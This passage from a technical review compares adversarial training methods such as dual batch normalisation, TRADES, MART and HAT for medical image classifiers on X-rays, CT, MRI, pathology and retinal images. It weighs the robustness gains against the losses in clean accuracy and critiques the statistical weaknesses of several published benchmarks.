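The three collections also differ in body part, scanner, image size and difficulty, so this comparison doesn't isolate the amount of data. Han and colleagues ran a better test by training on random samples of 1% (1,910 X-rays) and 10% (19,103 X-rays) of CheXpert. For three conditions (an enlarged heart, fluid in the lungs and a collapsed lung), the adversarially trained network did about as well with 10% of the X-rays as with all of them, which suggests that a shortage of data isn't the main problem.

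### Dual batch normalisation

Han and colleagues then tried a change to the network itself. Like most image networks, ResNet-50 contains batch normalisation layers, which keep the numbers passing through the network in a convenient range. Such a layer replaces each number x with

γ · (x − μ)/σ + β

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of that number over the current batch of images, and γ and β are weights that the network learns. After training, the layer uses running averages of μ and σ, so it can process one scan at a time.

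Dual batch normalisation gives the network two copies of every such layer, one for clean images and one for attacked images, while all the other weights are shared. Each round of training has four steps:

1. Take a batch of 64 scans and use PGD to make an attacked copy of each.
2. Pass the clean scans through the network with the clean copies of the normalisation layers, and compute the loss.
3. Pass the attacked scans through with the adversarial copies, and compute the loss.
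4. Add the two losses and update the weights. The shared weights respond to both losses, but each normalisation copy responds only to its own.

Han and colleagues justify the design with an approximation. For a small ε, the worst-case loss around a scan is roughly

L(x) + ε · Σ |∂L/∂xᵢ|

where the sum runs over all the pixels. Plain adversarial training therefore makes the network less sensitive to every pixel, including those that carry faint signs of disease. With two sets of normalisation layers, this penalty acts on the shared weights and the adversarial copies but not directly on the clean copies.

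The AUCs on clean scans were close to those of ordinary training, as Han and colleagues show in their supplement:

| Finding | Ordinary training | Dual batch normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| Lung CT: malignant tumour | 0.952 | 0.955 |
| Knee MRI: healthy ligament | 0.824 | 0.825 |
| Knee MRI: partial tear | 0.742 | 0.741 |
| Knee MRI: complete tear | 0.921 | 0.918 |
| X-ray: enlarged heart | 0.798 | 0.853 |
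| X-ray: fluid in the lungs (oedema) | 0.937 | 0.927 |
| X-ray: consolidation | 0.918 | 0.936 |
| X-ray: pneumonia | 0.857 | 0.794 |
| X-ray: partial lung collapse (atelectasis) | 0.808 | 0.818 |
| X-ray: collapsed lung (pneumothorax) | 0.865 | 0.791 |
| X-ray: fluid around the lungs (effusion) | 0.912 | 0.931 |

None of these differences is statistically significant, but that is weak evidence that there is no real difference. The CheXpert test set has only 202 X-rays, and Han and colleagues counted a difference as significant only if p was below 0.001. Sensitivity for a collapsed lung fell from 71.4% to 56.9%, about what we would expect if the set contained seven cases and one network detected five and the other four. A test this small could easily miss a loss of several points for one disease. Averaged over the seven X-ray findings, the AUC was 0.871 with ordinary training and 0.864 with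 dual batch normalisation, so a large overall loss is unlikely.

Pneumonia was also the main exception in the experiment with smaller samples. Both kinds of adversarially trained network were less accurate and less stable on it than the ordinary one. Han and colleagues suggest that there were too few cases, since only 2.4% of CheXpert is positive for pneumonia. Unreliable labels are another possible cause, because Han and colleagues counted scans labelled "uncertain" as positive. Their supplement lists 20,656 pneumonia X-rays among 224,316, or 9.2%, so about three-quarters of the positive labels seem to come from uncertain reports. Wrong labels should harm adversarial training more than ordinary training.

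Han and colleagues also tested the CheXpert networks on 22,433 X-rays from ChestX-ray8, a collection released by the US National Institutes of Health. Dual batch normalisation gave a higher AUC than plain adversarial training and nearly matched ordinary training, but it did slightly worse on enlarged hearts, oedema and atelectasis. This test set is about a hundred times larger than the CheXpert one, so the result is better evidence that any loss in AUC was small.

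### Which path a new scan would take

If a network has separate normalisation layers for clean and adversarial images, someone must choose which set to use before it can classify a scan. Xie and Yuille (2019) proposed this design as a defence in *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale*, but noted that nobody knows whether an image is clean or adversarial when making that choice. They therefore tested the two paths separately on ImageNet. The clean path classified 79.3% of unaltered photographs correctly, compared with 78.9% for ordinary training. The adversarial path classified 38.3% correctly under a 2,000-step PGD attack, compared with 39.2% for a network trained only on attacked images. Each path does well on the type of image it is meant for, but these scores don't show how robust the clean path is.

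Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Dual BN In Hybrid Adversarial Training*, tested both paths on both jobs, using CIFAR-10 and ε = 8/255:

| ResNet-18 trained on clean and attacked images | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Dual batch normalisation, clean path | 94.91% | 0.10% |
| Dual batch normalisation, adversarial path | 82.77% | 46.19% |
| Single batch normalisation | 88.06% | 7.03% |

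The clean path is accurate but no better protected than an undefended network, while the adversarial path is robust but has 12 points lower clean accuracy. The network with single batch normalisation still classified 49.75% of images correctly under ten-step PGD, so it would have looked like a good compromise if that weaker test had been the only one.

Zhang and colleagues also found that γ and β account for most of the difference between the paths. When they gave the network two sets of γ and β but only one set of means and standard deviations, one path still had 94.74% clean accuracy with almost no robustness, and the other had 81.86% clean accuracy and 44.63% robust accuracy. They describe the training as two tasks, accuracy and robustness, which would make a dual network two classifiers that share most of their weights.

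Han and colleagues' claim of equal accuracy rests on the clean path, and several of their results suggest that this path behaves like an ordinary network. It matched ordinary training even on the knee scans, the smallest collection, where plain adversarial training did badly. Its performance barely changed when they raised the training budget from 0.001 to 0.04 (about 10/255), although learning to resist an attack 40 times larger would normally reduce accuracy. They also found that only the adversarial path had the smooth loss around a scan that is typical of a robust network.

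The CIFAR-10 test doesn't prove that the clean path fails on X-rays, because it used photographs and a budget six times larger. Han and colleagues published their code and trained weights, so someone could settle the question by running AutoAttack on the clean path at 1.3/255. Until then, their result is good evidence that adversarial examples can be used as extra training data without harming accuracy on clean scans, but it does little to show that one classifier can be both robust and as accurate as an ordinary one.

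A hospital could send every scan down the adversarial path and accept the loss of accuracy, or use the clean path and probably give up the protection. Getting both benefits would require a detector that picks out attacked scans, and an attacker would then try to fool the detector.

### A later test on tumour slides

Several of the same researchers later tested dual batch normalisation on microscope slides. In *Adversarial attacks and adversarial robustness in computational pathology*, Ghaffari Laleh, Truhn and colleagues (2022) trained a ResNet-50 to distinguish three types of kidney cancer, using slides from 897 patients, and tested it on 249 patients from a different hospital. On clean slides, the AUC was 0.960 after ordinary training, 0.954 after plain adversarial training and 0.946 with dual batch normalisation. Under the strongest PGD attack in this comparison, the AUC fell to 0.429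 after ordinary training but was still 0.932 after plain adversarial training. Dual batch normalisation gave no more robustness than plain adversarial training, so it had no advantage in this study.

Adversarial training reduced performance more on a second task, distinguishing two types of stomach cancer, where the AUC fell from 0.782 to 0.754. This task had only 191 training patients, so the result is consistent with the idea that adversarial training reduces accuracy more when data are scarce. But the task was much harder for the ordinary network, which could also explain the larger drop.

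The losses were small partly because the perturbation budget was tiny. The strongest of these attacks used ε = 0.0015, which is about 0.4/255 if pixel values run from 0 to 1. That is less than half a grey level, so saving the image as an ordinary 8-bit file would normally round the change away.

Adversarial training also failed to protect the ResNet against AdvDrop, an attack that removes fine detail from an image instead of adding a pattern to it. Across three settings, AdvDrop changed 56% to 69% of the ordinary ResNet's answers and 69% to 76% of the adversarially trained one's. Without any defence, vision transformers resisted PGD better than the ResNet, with an AUC of 0.827 on attacked kidney slides. Adversarial training raised this to 0.906 but lowered their clean AUC from 0.958 to 0.938, a bigger loss than the ResNet's.

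### Radiologists' ratings of saliency maps

Doctors may also find it easier to see what robust networks respond to. Han and colleagues made saliency maps, which colour each pixel by how much a small change to it would affect the network's loss. Six radiologists with five to eight years of experience rated maps for 100 images of each type on a scale from 0 (no relation to the disease) to 5 (points to it clearly and unambiguously).

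| Images | Ordinary training | Plain adversarial training | Dual batch normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray | 0.57 | 2.20 | 2.69 |
| Knee MRI | 0.49 | 0.74 | 2.17 |
| Lung CT | 0.47 | 2.32 | 2.50 |

All six radiologists rated the dual network's maps higher on average than the ordinary network's for every type of image. The improvement is large, but no average reached 3, the rating that means a "definite partial correlation" with the disease.

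The improvement doesn't seem to come just from training on more varied images. When Han and colleagues trained networks on X-rays with random noise added, one radiologist gave those networks' maps average ratings of 1.14 and 1.35, compared with 2.14 for maps from adversarially trained networks. The radiologists only judged the maps and did not use them for diagnosis, and Han and colleagues say it is still an open question whether such maps make diagnosis more accurate. The maps also show raw gradients, which look almost like noise for ordinary networks, so a different way of drawing the maps might narrow the gap.

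### Training on scans with deliberately wrong labels

Mouton and colleagues tested whether adversarial training lowers accuracy because it stops a network from using non-robust features. They first had to show that such features help classify medical images, so they repeated the relabelling experiment of Ilyas and colleagues on five MedMNIST datasets. They took each scan that an ordinary network had classified correctly and used 100-step PGD, with ε = 4/255, to make the network assign it to a random class. They then gave the scan that label and trained a new network only on the altered scans. A healthy chest X-ray might be labelled "pneumonia", so the new network could learn to classify unaltered scans only from the perturbations.

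The new networks did much better than guessing. Their balanced accuracy was 59.24% on PathMNIST (nine types of bowel tissue), where guessing gives 11%, and 81.62% on PneumoniaMNIST (chest X-rays in two classes), where guessing gives 50%. Patterns too faint for a person to notice can therefore carry a lot of information about the diagnosis, at least in these small images. The experiment can't show whether that information reflects disease or quirks in how the hospital made the images.

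Mouton and colleagues then used TRADES, with β = 5 and ε = 4/255, to train networks that rely mainly on robust features. They searched widely for the best settings for both ordinary and adversarial training, so the loss of accuracy is unlikely to come from careless tuning. Balanced accuracy on clean images fell from 88.55% to 76.08% on PathMNIST and from 82.90% to 72.60% on OctMNIST, a set of retinal scans. Across the five datasets the loss was between 2 and 12 points. Under AutoAttack the ordinary networks got almost nothing right, while the adversarially trained ones did much better:

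| Adversarially trained network | Clean balanced accuracy | Under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| PathMNIST (bowel tissue) | 76.08% | 57.45% |
| OctMNIST (retinal scans) | 72.60% | 59.00% |
| OrganSMNIST (organs on CT) | 73.71% | 67.88% |
| BreastMNIST (ultrasound) | 74.75% | 64.79% |
| PneumoniaMNIST (chest X-rays) | 83.68% | 73.85% |

PathMNIST had the largest loss of the five datasets, although it has about 90,000 training images, far more than BreastMNIST. This doesn't fit the view that the cost disappears with enough data, and is closer to the theory of Chen and colleagues that extra data can widen the gap. However, the datasets also differ in their number of classes and in how much fine texture matters.

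The larger budget may explain why the losses were bigger than those Han and colleagues reported, since 4/255 is about three times 1.3/255. When Mouton and colleagues raised the budget to 8/255, clean accuracy fell slightly further. Bunzel found a similar pattern on CIFAR-10, where robust models lost an average of 3.5 points when trained against a fairly weak ℓ2 attack and 7.6 points when trained against ℓ∞ attacks at 8/255. The two medical studies also used different image sizes and performance measures, so their results don't show how much clean accuracy falls with each increase in ε.

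If balanced accuracy stands in for accuracy, c is 12.5 points and g is about 57.5 on PathMNIST. By the break-even rule for attacks, p > c/(c + g), adversarial training then reduces total errors only if attackers alter more than about 18% of the images. The threshold for OctMNIST is about 15%.

### Blur, noise and scans from other hospitals

Mouton and colleagues also tested their networks on image changes not made by an attacker, using MedMNIST-C, a version of the test sets with artificial blur, noise, contrast changes and compression. Adversarial training helped on four of the five datasets. On PathMNIST, the ordinary network's balanced accuracy fell to 24.89%, while the adversarially trained network's was 45.78%. On OctMNIST, the figures were 27.72% and 60.90%.

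The exception was PneumoniaMNIST, a set of X-rays on which even the network that had learned only from perturbations did well under corruption. Mouton and colleagues don't explain this result, but it shows that a feature can be easy for an attacker to reverse and still survive ordinary blur and noise.

*Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification* (Zhang, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) also found that two ordinary ResNets lost accuracy on randomly corrupted PathMNIST images. A ResNet-18 with 90.68% clean accuracy was right only 66% of the time with defocus blur and 40% with motion blur. A larger ResNet-50 did about as well with motion blur, at 41%. The study did not test adversarial training, so it does not show whether that would reduce the loss.

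Corrupted scans are surely more common than attacked ones, but they would still have to be very common to justify adversarial training on accuracy alone. On PathMNIST, adversarial training lowers accuracy by 12.5 points on clean images and raises it by 20.9 on corrupted ones. By the same break-even calculation, it improves overall accuracy only if more than 37% of images are as severely corrupted as those in MedMNIST-C. The threshold for OctMNIST is 24%. A hospital that expects blurred images could instead add blur to its training scans, which takes much less computation. Mouton and colleagues did not compare adversarial training with this method, and they note that it might shrink the gap.

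Scans from other hospitals are a more realistic test, and adversarial training has done less well on them. On Han and colleagues' external X-rays, the network with plain adversarial training had a lower AUC than the ordinary network. Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues also used test slides from a different source for both of their pathology tasks, and adversarial training slightly reduced the AUC on each. Hospitals differ in their patients, their equipment and the way their doctors assign labels, and resistance to small pixel changes may not help much with these differences.

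### CT, mammography and brain MRI

Joel, Umrao and colleagues (2021), in *Using Adversarial Images to Assess the Stability of Deep Learning Models*, trained networks to recognise cancer in 2,600 lung nodules on CT, 1,696 breast lesions on mammograms and 4,000 brain lesions on MRI. They used a pretrained VGG16, an older network design. For adversarial training, they attacked half the images in each batch with PGD and left the other half clean. The table shows accuracy, with attacks at ε = 0.002, or about 0.5/255.

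| Scans | Ordinary network, clean | Ordinary network, attacked | Adversarially trained network, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lung CT | 75.41% | 26.92% | 67.72% |
| Mammography | 76.43% | 27.68% | 63.39% |
| Brain MRI | 93.64% | 24.32% | 87.20% |

The defence recovered most of the accuracy lost to the attack, although the attack was weak. The tables omit the adversarially trained networks' clean accuracy, but their accuracy under attack gives a rough lower bound, because a network is almost always at least as accurate on clean images as on attacked ones. Under FGSM, a weaker attack than PGD, these networks scored 70.75% on CT, 64.29% on mammography and 88.64% on MRI. Adversarial training therefore probably lowered clean accuracy by no more than about 5 points on CT and MRI, and 12 on mammography.

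Joel and colleagues also found that when the training attack exceeded a certain budget, the networks stopped learning and did badly on both clean and attacked images. The researchers settled on budgets of 0.002 to 0.004 for the scans, compared with 0.02 for CIFAR-10. The usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255, or 0.031, is 8 to 16 times larger than those scan budgets, so a developer who copied it could end up with a useless classifier. Mouton and colleagues' networks did learn at 8/255, but on images of only 32 × 32 pixels, whereas the CT and MRI images in Joel and colleagues' study were 224 × 224.

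Adversarial perturbations can also help doctors find scans that a network is likely to misclassify, without changing the network. Joel and colleagues measured how small a perturbation could change the network's answer on each test image, then removed the 20% of images whose answers were easiest to change. The ordinary network's accuracy on the rest rose to 81.31% for CT, 80.13% for mammography and 98.82% for MRI. The CT figures imply that the network was wrong about nearly half of the removed images. A hospital could send such scans to a radiologist and let the classifier handle the others. This would reduce mistakes on unaltered scans, but an attacker could still alter the scans left to the classifier.

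### What a few points would mean in screening

The numbers below are hypothetical. Suppose 10,000 people attend a screening programme and 100 of them (1%) have the disease. A classifier with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity finds 90 of the 100 cases, misses 10 and raises 990 false alarms among the 9,900 healthy people. The table shows what happens if adversarial training makes the classifier less accurate.

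| Effect of adversarial training | Missed cases | False alarms | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No loss | 10 | 990 | 90.00% |
| Sensitivity falls by 3 points | 13 | 990 | 89.97% |
| Specificity falls by 3 points | 10 | 1,287 | 87.03% |
| Both fall by 3 points | 13 | 1,287 | 87.00% |
| Both fall by 10 points | 20 | 1,980 | 80.00% |

At 1% prevalence, a three-point fall in sensitivity means three more missed patients for every 100 with the disease but lowers accuracy by only 0.03 points, so a study that reports only accuracy could fail to show it.

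The developer can regain sensitivity by lowering the threshold, but this causes more false alarms. The pneumonia results of Han and colleagues show a similar pattern. Sensitivity was 100% for both networks, but specificity was 72.7% with ordinary training and 58.8% with dual batch normalisation. In this imaginary programme, false alarms would rise from about 2,700 to about 4,080. The real difference could be much larger or smaller, because those percentages come from only 202 X-rays.

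Whether the defence reduces missed diagnoses depends on how often attackers alter scans to hide disease. Suppose the ordinary classifier misses every diseased patient whose scan an attacker alters, while the robust one detects 60% of them but has a sensitivity three percentage points lower on unaltered scans. The robust classifier then misses fewer patients overall only if attackers alter the scans of at least five of every 100 diseased patients.

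## Natural-image adversarial training methods compared on medical datasets

Adversarial training protects networks on scans much as it does on photographs, but developers have to choose its settings separately for each kind of scan, and published rankings are a poor guide to which method to use. Most of the dozens of variants were tuned on CIFAR-10. The few studies that compare them on medical images tend to have small test sets, poor undefended models or weak attacks, and any of these can cause the wrong method to rank first.

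### Three more training methods

Plain PGD training and TRADES are the usual starting points. Yisen Wang and colleagues introduced a third method, MART (misclassification-aware adversarial training), in 2020. It concentrates on images that the network gets wrong even before an attack. Its loss for one image is

BCE(y, f(x + δ*)) + λ · KL(f(x) ‖ f(x + δ*)) · (1 − p)

where p is the probability that the network gives the correct label on the clean image. BCE is the ordinary loss on the attacked image plus a penalty on the likeliest wrong class. The factor 1 − p is close to 0 when the network is confident and right, so the network works hardest at keeping its output stable on the images it finds difficult.

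HAT (helper-based adversarial training) is designed to reduce the drop in clean accuracy. Rahul Rade and Seyed-Mohsen Moosavi-Dezfooli, who published it in 2021, argue that adversarial training pushes the decision boundary further from the training images than robustness requires. HAT uses a loss like that of TRADES and adds a "helper" image with twice the perturbation of the attacked image. The network learns to give the helper the label that an ordinary network gives the attacked image, which stops the boundary from moving too far.

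*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Deep Diagnostic Models by Adversarial Attack* (2021) introduced multi-perturbations adversarial training (MPAdvT) specifically for diagnosis. MPAdvT extends PGD training from one kind of perturbation to several.

### A benchmark on retinas and moles

Dong and colleagues compared all five methods on the Messidor retinal photographs and the ISIC skin images. They trained each network at ε = 8/255 for 100 epochs. The table shows a ResNet-18's accuracy on the two-class Messidor task, with AutoAttack at three budgets.

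| Training method | Clean | 1/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 71.3% | 12.8% | 0% | 0% |
| PGD | 58.8% | 57.5% | 52.3% | 42.1% |
| TRADES | 62.1% | 58.3% | 46.3% | 25.4% |
| MART | 55.0% | 54.6% | 52.5% | 49.2% |
| HAT | 62.5% | 56.7% | 46.3% | 20.0% |
| MPAdvT | 59.5% | 58.7% | 52.5% | 42.7% |

An attack at 1/255 severely reduces the accuracy of the undefended network, but it lowers accuracy by less than six percentage points for networks trained with any of the five defences.

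The methods' ranking depends on the perturbation size. MART comes last at 1/255 and first at 8/255, while HAT has the highest clean accuracy of the five and the lowest accuracy at 8/255. The ranking is different on the two-class ISIC skin-image task, where HAT leads at 1/255 with 63.2%, but at 8/255 MPAdvT leads with 35.7% and TRADES comes last with 18.9%.

The methods differ less in accuracy when the attacker lacks the weights. Dong and colleagues transferred PGD attacks from a MobileNetV2 to the Messidor networks. At 8/255, the ordinary network's accuracy fell to 10.4%, while the defended networks all scored between 50.0% and 56.1%. The attack might lower accuracy further if the attacker guessed that the target was adversarially trained and trained the surrogate in the same way.

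### A program that always gives the same answer

MART's scores barely change under attack, which could mean that the network is robust or that its predictions hardly depend on the image. Messidor has 546 photographs of eyes without retinopathy and 654 with it. If those are the two classes, always predicting retinopathy would be about 54.5% accurate under any attack, and MART's clean accuracy is only slightly higher, at 55.0%. If the task instead groups mild retinopathy with the healthy eyes, the larger class makes up 58.3% of the images, and MART is less accurate than always predicting that class.

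The form of MART's loss makes this outcome plausible. When a network is unsure about nearly every image, the factor 1 − p stays large, and the easiest way to keep the output stable is to make it nearly the same for every image. Accuracy alone can't prove that this happened, but balanced accuracy or counts of correct and wrong answers for each class would settle it.

At 8/255, the constant answer is more accurate than every method in the table. The same is true on the four-class version of the task, where always answering "healthy" is right about 45.5% of the time and the best accuracy Dong and colleagues report under AutoAttack at 8/255, with any method or network, is 43.9%. On the three-class skin task, always answering "mole" is right more than 60% of the time, and the best defended network scores 34.7%. A defended network may still be more useful because it can find some diseased patients,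 but these accuracies don't show how many.

The loss in clean accuracy from a defence can also look small when the ordinary network is weak. On the four-class task, the ordinary ResNet-18 gets 50.0%, only 4.5 points better than always answering "healthy". PGD training lowers this by 3.3 points to 46.7%, which removes about three-quarters of that advantage. On the two-class task, it removes 12.5 points of an advantage of about 17, again roughly three-quarters. Dong and colleagues describe the loss in clean performance as slight, which is hard to reconcile with these figures.

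HAT appears to improve clean accuracy on the two-class skin task, from 64.9% to 68.6%, but this is probably because the ordinary network was badly trained. Better retinal classifiers also exist, such as the one Finlayson and colleagues attacked, which was 91% accurate. A defence might reduce clean accuracy by a larger or smaller amount when it starts from a network that good.

### What 240 test images can settle

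Dong and colleagues had only 240 Messidor photographs left for testing. If a network is right half the time, the 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 240) ≈ 6.3 percentage points

TRADES and HAT have clean accuracies of 62.1% and 62.5%, a difference of one photograph. At 8/255, the 29-point gap between MART and HAT is far too large to be explained by chance in the choice of test images. But these intervals don't account for the random starting weights, which can noticeably change the results when the same network is trained again.

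Some of the figures can't come from a single test on 240 photographs. For example, MPAdvT's clean accuracy on the four-class task is 47.3%, but 113 correct answers would give 47.1% and 114 would give 47.5%. The figure may be an average over several runs or come from a different split of the data, and in either case it is not strictly comparable with the others.

Repeating the training would take little time. PGD training took 53.5 seconds per pass on one graphics card, or about an hour and a half for the full 100 passes, while ordinary training took 16.2 seconds per pass. A researcher could make the comparison much more reliable by training with each method ten times and rotating the test set so that every photograph is used for testing.

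### The order changes with the network

Dong and colleagues repeated the four-class task with MobileNetV2, which is smaller than ResNet-18, and Wide-ResNet-28-10, which is about three times as large as ResNet-18. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255.

| Training method | MobileNetV2 | ResNet-18 | Wide-ResNet-28-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 48.5% / 0% | 50.0% / 0% | 63.7% / 0% |
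| PGD | 44.9% / 24.2% | 46.7% / 28.3% | 57.9% / 41.5% |
| TRADES | 43.6% / 25.0% | 44.6% / 12.5% | 58.5% / 42.8% |
| MART | 40.8% / 26.8% | 42.5% / 36.7% | 56.6% / 40.3% |
| HAT | 46.1% / 27.5% | 46.7% / 1.7% | 61.2% / 43.9% |
| MPAdvT | 45.6% / 27.0% | 47.3% / 29.8% | 59.2% / 43.7% |

HAT has the lowest robust accuracy on ResNet-18, at 1.7%, but the highest on the other two networks. MART ranks first on ResNet-18 and last on the Wide-ResNet. However, the five robust accuracies on the Wide-ResNet span only 3.6 points, or about nine photographs, so HAT's lead there is very weak evidence that it is the better method.

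Dong and colleagues suggest that PGD training and MART did better on ResNet-18 because of how they generate attacks during training. Both search for the perturbation that most raises the loss on the correct label, whereas TRADES and HAT search for the one that most changes the network's output. But each method generates attacks the same way on the other two networks, where HAT does best. Network size can't explain HAT's result either, since HAT does far better on both the smaller and the larger network than on ResNet-18. A difference in settings, such as the weight β, seems more likely.

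Among HAT, TRADES and MART, MART ranked first and HAT last with ResNet-18 on Messidor. The order is nearly reversed on CIFAR-10. RobustBench lists three CIFAR-10 models trained with the same 500,000 extra photographs: HAT with 62.83% robust accuracy, a model based on TRADES with 59.53%, and MART with 56.29%. HAT's network is a little deeper than the other two, however.

Methods also tend to score similarly on photographs. *Parameter Interpolation Adversarial Training for Robust Image Classification* (2025) compared a new method with four established ones, including PGD training, TRADES and MART, on three image datasets. Under AutoAttack, the new method beat the best of the four by 0.40, 1.96 and 2.17 points. A two-point lead can be meaningful on CIFAR-10, whose 10,000 test photographs give a margin of error of about one point, but on a test set of 240 retinal photographs it is a difference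 of only five images.

### A rise in clean accuracy on chest X-rays

Adversarial training improved one of Dong and colleagues' classifiers on clean images. They trained a ResNet-18 to recognise 14 diseases on 8,000 X-rays from ChestX-ray14. Its mean clean AUC across the diseases was 0.710 with ordinary training, 0.714 with PGD training at 8/255 and 0.736 with PGD training at 4/255. MPAdvT gave 0.702 at 8/255 and 0.723 at 4/255.

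They attribute the improvement to the similarity of chest X-rays, which share the same background and anatomy. Small perturbations then work as data augmentation, giving the network slightly altered copies of its training images that help it learn patterns that hold for new patients. This fits Tsipras and colleagues' finding that, on photographs and digits, adversarial training raised clean accuracy only when training images were scarce.

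The result still doesn't show that X-ray classifiers can gain robustness without losing clean accuracy. CheXNet, which was trained on most of the collection's 112,120 images, has an average AUC of about 0.84, so the ordinary network in this comparison had a lot of room to improve. Ordinary augmentation or stronger regularisation might have raised its AUC just as much. The average is also noisy because hernia appears in about 0.2% of the collection, or around four of the 2,000 test images, and chance variation in the hernia AUC alone could move the average by about 0.01.

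Adversarial training protects these networks only against small perturbations. The networks trained at 4/255 and 8/255 both keep an AUC above 0.65 under an attack at 1/255. Under PGD at 4/255, their AUCs are 0.517 and 0.531, close to chance. At 8/255, the usual budget for CIFAR-10, the AUCs fall to 0.304 and 0.355, which means both networks rank most attacked diseased scans below healthy ones.

### How hard is the task?

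Adversarial training also works on MedNIST, a public teaching dataset of 58,954 small medical images. There it can protect a network even against types of attack not used in training, but how well it works depends heavily on ε and on the share of adversarial images in the training data.

MedNIST tests whether a network can tell apart six kinds of image, such as hand X-rays, head CTs and breast MRIs, and involves no diagnosis. Ordinary networks classify nearly every image correctly. The classes are also very far apart, and Yang and colleagues proved that a classifier can be both accurate and robust in that situation. Success on MedNIST confirms that adversarial training runs properly on medical images, but it is little evidence that the method would help detect a tumour that differs from the surrounding tissue by a few grey levels.

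### Are larger networks more robust?

On photographs, larger networks usually gain more from adversarial training, and Mądry and colleagues considered size essential. *On the role of deep learning model complexity in adversarial robustness* tested whether this holds for scans, using ResNets of 8, 20, 32 and 50 layers trained from random weights. The table shows their accuracy on clean images and under 20-step PGD after adversarial training.

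| Network | Chest X-ray, clean / 10/255 | Skin, clean / 1/255 | Retinal OCT, clean / 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-8 | 94.0% / 82.1% | 88.1% / 82.4% | 78.1% / 47.3% |
| ResNet-20 | 88.3% / 74.1% | 89.6% / 74.5% | 71.0% / 62.6% |
| ResNet-32 | 84.9% / 73.0% | 88.0% / 80.0% | 62.8% / 57.1% |
| ResNet-50 | 89.9% / 61.1% | 89.6% / 74.9% | 88.7% / 68.0% |

The smallest network was the most robust on chest X-rays and skin images, and the largest was the most robust on OCT. The OCT dataset has four classes instead of two and is by far the biggest of the three, with 84,495 images, so a large network may help when the task is hard and data are plentiful. Dong and colleagues' results don't fit this explanation, because their largest network was clearly the best on Messidor with only 960 training images.

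Both studies better fit the rule that the network with the highest clean accuracy after adversarial training tends to be the most robust. That network was ResNet-8 on the X-rays, ResNet-50 on OCT and the Wide-ResNet on Messidor. On the skin images, where the four clean accuracies were almost equal, ResNet-8 did best.

Among undefended networks, a plain network with five convolutional layers was surprisingly robust, keeping 88.4% accuracy on chest X-rays at ε = 1/255, while ResNet-50 fell to 0.8%. That gap is too large to be chance, even with only about 150 test images per class. But the researchers used only FGSM and PGD, so some of the small network's accuracy may come from gradient masking, which a test with the Square attack would reveal. PGD also targeted the least likely class instead of any wrong class, which makes no difference with two classes but makes the attack harder with four.

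### Which network design?

Neethunath, Gladston Raj and Pradeepan (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning in Medical Imaging*, compared five designs on 3,297 images of benign and malignant skin lesions. They trained with PGD at 2/255 and tested at 4/255. The last column shows results on their strongest test, which they call AutoAttack, although it includes only Square and one version of APGD, two of AutoAttack's four attacks.

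| Network | Ordinary, clean | Defended, clean | Defended, FGSM | Defended, PGD | Defended, reduced AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 88.94% | 60.15% | 82.73% | 66.21% | 27.88% |
| DenseNet-121 | 89.55% | 70.15% | 85.61% | 64.70% | 46.97% |
| MobileNetV2 | 85.15% | 70.15% | 66.36% | 19.85% | 0.15% |
| EfficientNet-B2 | 88.03% | 46.52% | 80.76% | 46.06% | 7.42% |
| ConvNeXt | 87.73% | 82.27% | 81.21% | 78.64% | 73.79% |

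ConvNeXt, a convolutional network that uses ideas from vision transformers, looks far better than the rest. Adversarial training lowered its clean accuracy by 5.5 points and raised its accuracy under attack by 61 points. By the break-even rule, the defence improves overall accuracy if attackers alter more than about 8% of images.

But something went wrong with at least three of the other networks. FGSM raised EfficientNet's accuracy from 46.52% to 80.76%, which a competent attack never does. *Does simple trump complex?* (2025) warns that adversarial training can overfit to particular attacks. FGSM uses the correct label to compute its perturbation, which can leave a trace of that label in the image, and these networks may have learned to use that trace.

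Batch normalisation may also explain why four of the networks did worse than ConvNeXt. All four use it, and a network trained only on attacked images stores averages that may not suit clean ones. ConvNeXt instead normalises each image separately. If batch normalisation is the cause, the differences in the study's results come from the training procedure and don't show which designs are better.

Neethunath and colleagues suggest that MobileNetV2 and EfficientNet are hard to defend because they rely on depth-wise convolutions, which process each channel of the image separately to save computation. ConvNeXt also uses them, so they can't be the whole explanation. Dong and colleagues also got 23% to 27% robust accuracy from MobileNetV2 on skin images at twice the budget, though with three classes and a different dataset. The dermoscopy comparison is based on only one training run per network,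 as its authors acknowledge.

Wasserman (2022), in *Adversarially Robust Medical Classification via Attentive Convolutional Neural Networks*, instead added an attention block to two undefended networks. The block lets a network give more weight to some regions of an image. It clearly helped ResNet-50 on skin lesions, where the network's accuracy without the block fell to zero at ε = 0.01. It made almost no difference to InceptionResNetV2 on skin lesions and made that network less robust on collapsed lungs.

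Wasserman's ResNet-50 results for collapsed lungs are another reason to check class balance. Both versions still had 80.5% accuracy at ε = 0.32, which allows changes of up to about a third of the intensity range, whereas Finlayson and colleagues reduced a similar network to 0% at ε = 0.02. Either Wasserman's attack failed or his networks classified most images as "no collapsed lung", and neither would be evidence of robustness.

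### Combining attacks with ordinary augmentation

Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Training with Data Augmentation for Medical Imaging Classification*, tried to get resistance to attacks and to changes in image contrast from the same training. Their method, RTDA, has the loss

CE(y, f(x + δ*)) + λ · JSD(f(x), f(g(x)), f(x + δ*))

where g(x) is a copy of the scan with randomly chosen alterations, including changes in contrast. JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, takes the average of the network's three outputs and measures how far each one is from it. The first term teaches the network to classify attacked scans, and the second teaches it to treat the clean, altered and attacked copies alike.

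One study trained five networks per method on each of three datasets, which makes its comparison more reliable than one based on single runs. RTDA did best on mammograms. On chest X-rays, plain adversarial training beat it by 3 to 5 points under stronger attacks, and none of the methods that trained on attacked images lost clean accuracy. On lung ultrasound, plain adversarial training was again at least as robust as RTDA, and both methods lowered clean accuracy. The best method therefore varied by scan type, even though the same team ran all the tests.

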